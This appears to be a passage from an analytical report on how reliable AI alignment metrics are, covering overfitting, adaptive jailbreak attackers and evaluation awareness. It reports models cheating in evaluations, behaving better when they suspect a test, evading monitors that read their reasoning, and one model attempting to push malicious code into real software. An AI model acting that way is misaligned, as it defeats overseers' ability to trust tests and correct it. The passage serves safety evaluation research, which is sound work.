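What a score means therefore depends partly on whether gains carry over to other benchmarks. When Anthropic's agents had only one prompt-injection benchmark to optimise, their best method failed on two others they had never seen. A team that builds on such a method improves its score but makes little other progress.

Crediting alignment research with the progress also requires assuming that greater capability didn't cause it. Suppose a new model scores 12 points higher on a truthfulness test, and the trend across other models suggests that its extra capability accounts for 9 of those points. When scores are near 50%, about 130 questions per model are enough to detect a 12-point gain, but detecting the remaining 3 points takes about 2,100. Uncertainty about the trend raises that number further.

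### Losses too small to notice

Checking each change against a second measure, such as false refusals, catches large losses but misses small ones, which add up. If fifty changes each raise the false refusal rate by 0.2 points, the rate rises by 10 points in total, but a test with a 2-point margin would probably miss every step.

The second measure therefore needs to be about as precise as the first. A team can also compare each new version with both the last version and the original model, so that the combined loss becomes large enough to see.

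### Researchers who overfit and attackers who adapt

Optimisation undermines the assumption that a test is independent of the model. When a team chooses its next change by looking at earlier scores, the model comes to depend on the test even if no test question enters its training data. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that this can greatly widen a score's margin of error, though it doesn't always make the score useless. If a team tries 150 useless changes and wants only a 5% chance that any of them appears to move the score by 2 points or more, it needs about 16,000 questions per model, compared with 4,800 for a single change. It needs more still if each choice depends on the last result.

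Commercial leaderboards add an incentive to overfit. Stanford HAI cites research on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Developers who can test several versions privately may publish only the luckiest one's score, and training on more Arena-style data raises scores on tests derived from the site. Models can also exploit a test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations, where a model may seem to have solved a hard task when it has only found a flaw in the task.

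Keeping test questions hidden helps with overfitting, but much less with attackers, who look for whatever the current defences miss. Next year's attacks therefore won't come from the same population as this year's, and even 300,000 trials without a failure against known attacks would be almost no evidence of how a model would handle a new one. Jailbreak tests need a steady supply of new attacks, run on both old and new models.

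### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. It threatens almost every alignment metric, because a model that behaves well only during tests would get excellent scores. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

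OpenAI has found something similar with GPT-6.2 Astra. The model's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), says that it showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that the company also monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses AI agents to look for misbehaviour.

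A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged awareness of a test to have shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic didn't say whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

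How much a test understates bad behaviour depends on how often the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a test finds bad behaviour in 3% of runs, and the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, but only because it suspects one. If it suspects a test in 43% of runs, it misbehaves in about 5% of the others. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, it misbehaves in 75% of the others. Mythos 5.2 is probably nowhere near this worst case, but we can't rule it out from the test score alone.

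*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) measured the effect directly in a small experiment. Two models were given a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark on agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

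The newer model cheated 40% less often than the older one without the line, and 87% less often with it. More than half of the apparent progress could therefore depend on whether the model thinks someone is testing it. The results come from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

Awareness can also make behaviour look worse. During a cybersecurity test in July, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software that real people maintained. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment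 failure even if the model reasons that nothing is real.

Newer models behaved better in this situation, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The experts AISI interviewed for Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues' *Loss of Oversight* (2026) also disagree about whether staged tests of misalignment give any meaningful evidence.

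Reading a model's reasoning may not settle such disputes for much longer. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, whereas the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this might also recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, so the share of runs that mention testing could fall while awareness of testing rose.

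Testers could instead run each test with and without signs that it is a test, and report the difference in behaviour. In peralice's experiment, the difference was 4 points for Fable 5.1 and 27 for Fable 5.2. A difference close to zero would make the main score more trustworthy, but only if the version without the signs looks like ordinary use to the model.

### Six areas compared

In the table, "strong" means the usual metrics have the property, "partial" means they have it in some cases, and "weak" means they mostly lack it. Counting the strong ratings in a column would be misleading, because a single weak property can stop gains from building up.

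| Property | Jailbreak resistance | Calibration | Truthfulness | Refusal precision | Auditing | Scalable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed right answer | Partial: graders miss some harmful answers | Strong: confidence has a known outcome to match | Strong for facts, weaker for what a model believes | Partial: people disagree about partial answers | Partial: only planted faults have known answers | Weak: no key exists for questions beyond experts |
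| Precision | Partial: automated tests allow many trials, but expert times vary hugely | Partial: the main exam has only 2,500 questions | Partial: leading scores can shift by 2–3 points | Partial: very low error rates depend on a few prompts | Weak: the main benchmark has only 14 planted behaviours | Partial: practice tasks allow many trials |
| Low cost and repeatability | Partial: software is cheap, but experts are slow | Strong: the calculation takes minutes | Strong: a model can mark short answers | Strong: a model can mark refusals | Partial: agents can repeat audits, but test models take months to build | Partial: only practice tasks are cheap |
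| Transfer to other tests | Weak: new attacks often beat defences that stopped old ones | Weak: a correction for one subject often fails on another | Partial: knowing more facts needn't reduce lying | Partial: some tests rank models very differently | Weak: tools that found planted faults didn't help with natural ones | Partial: gains reached maths and code, but not production training |
| Separability from capability | Strong: exam scores explain little of the variation | Partial: it requires splitting the Brier score, which leaderboards don't do | Partial: lucky guesses still count as knowledge | Partial: matched models isolate a method, but releases mix causes | Strong: using the same auditor isolates a tool's effect | Partial: results depend on what the student already knows |
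| Paired measure of cost | Partial: false refusals are easy to count, but attack leaderboards omit them | Strong: accuracy on the same questions | Strong: accuracy exposes excessive caution | Strong: each error rate shows the cost of lowering the other | Weak: one right guess in ten counts as success, so false accusations cost nothing | Weak: the standard score ignores the cost of supervision |
| Validity under optimisation | Weak: attackers adapt to every repair | Partial: a model can get a perfect calibration error with useless confidence | Partial: private questions and penalties help, but models may lie less when they suspect a test | Partial: new prompts help, but old public tests no longer separate good models | Weak: scores depend on how researchers planted the fault, and models may recognise audits | Weak: agents found several ways to exploit the score |
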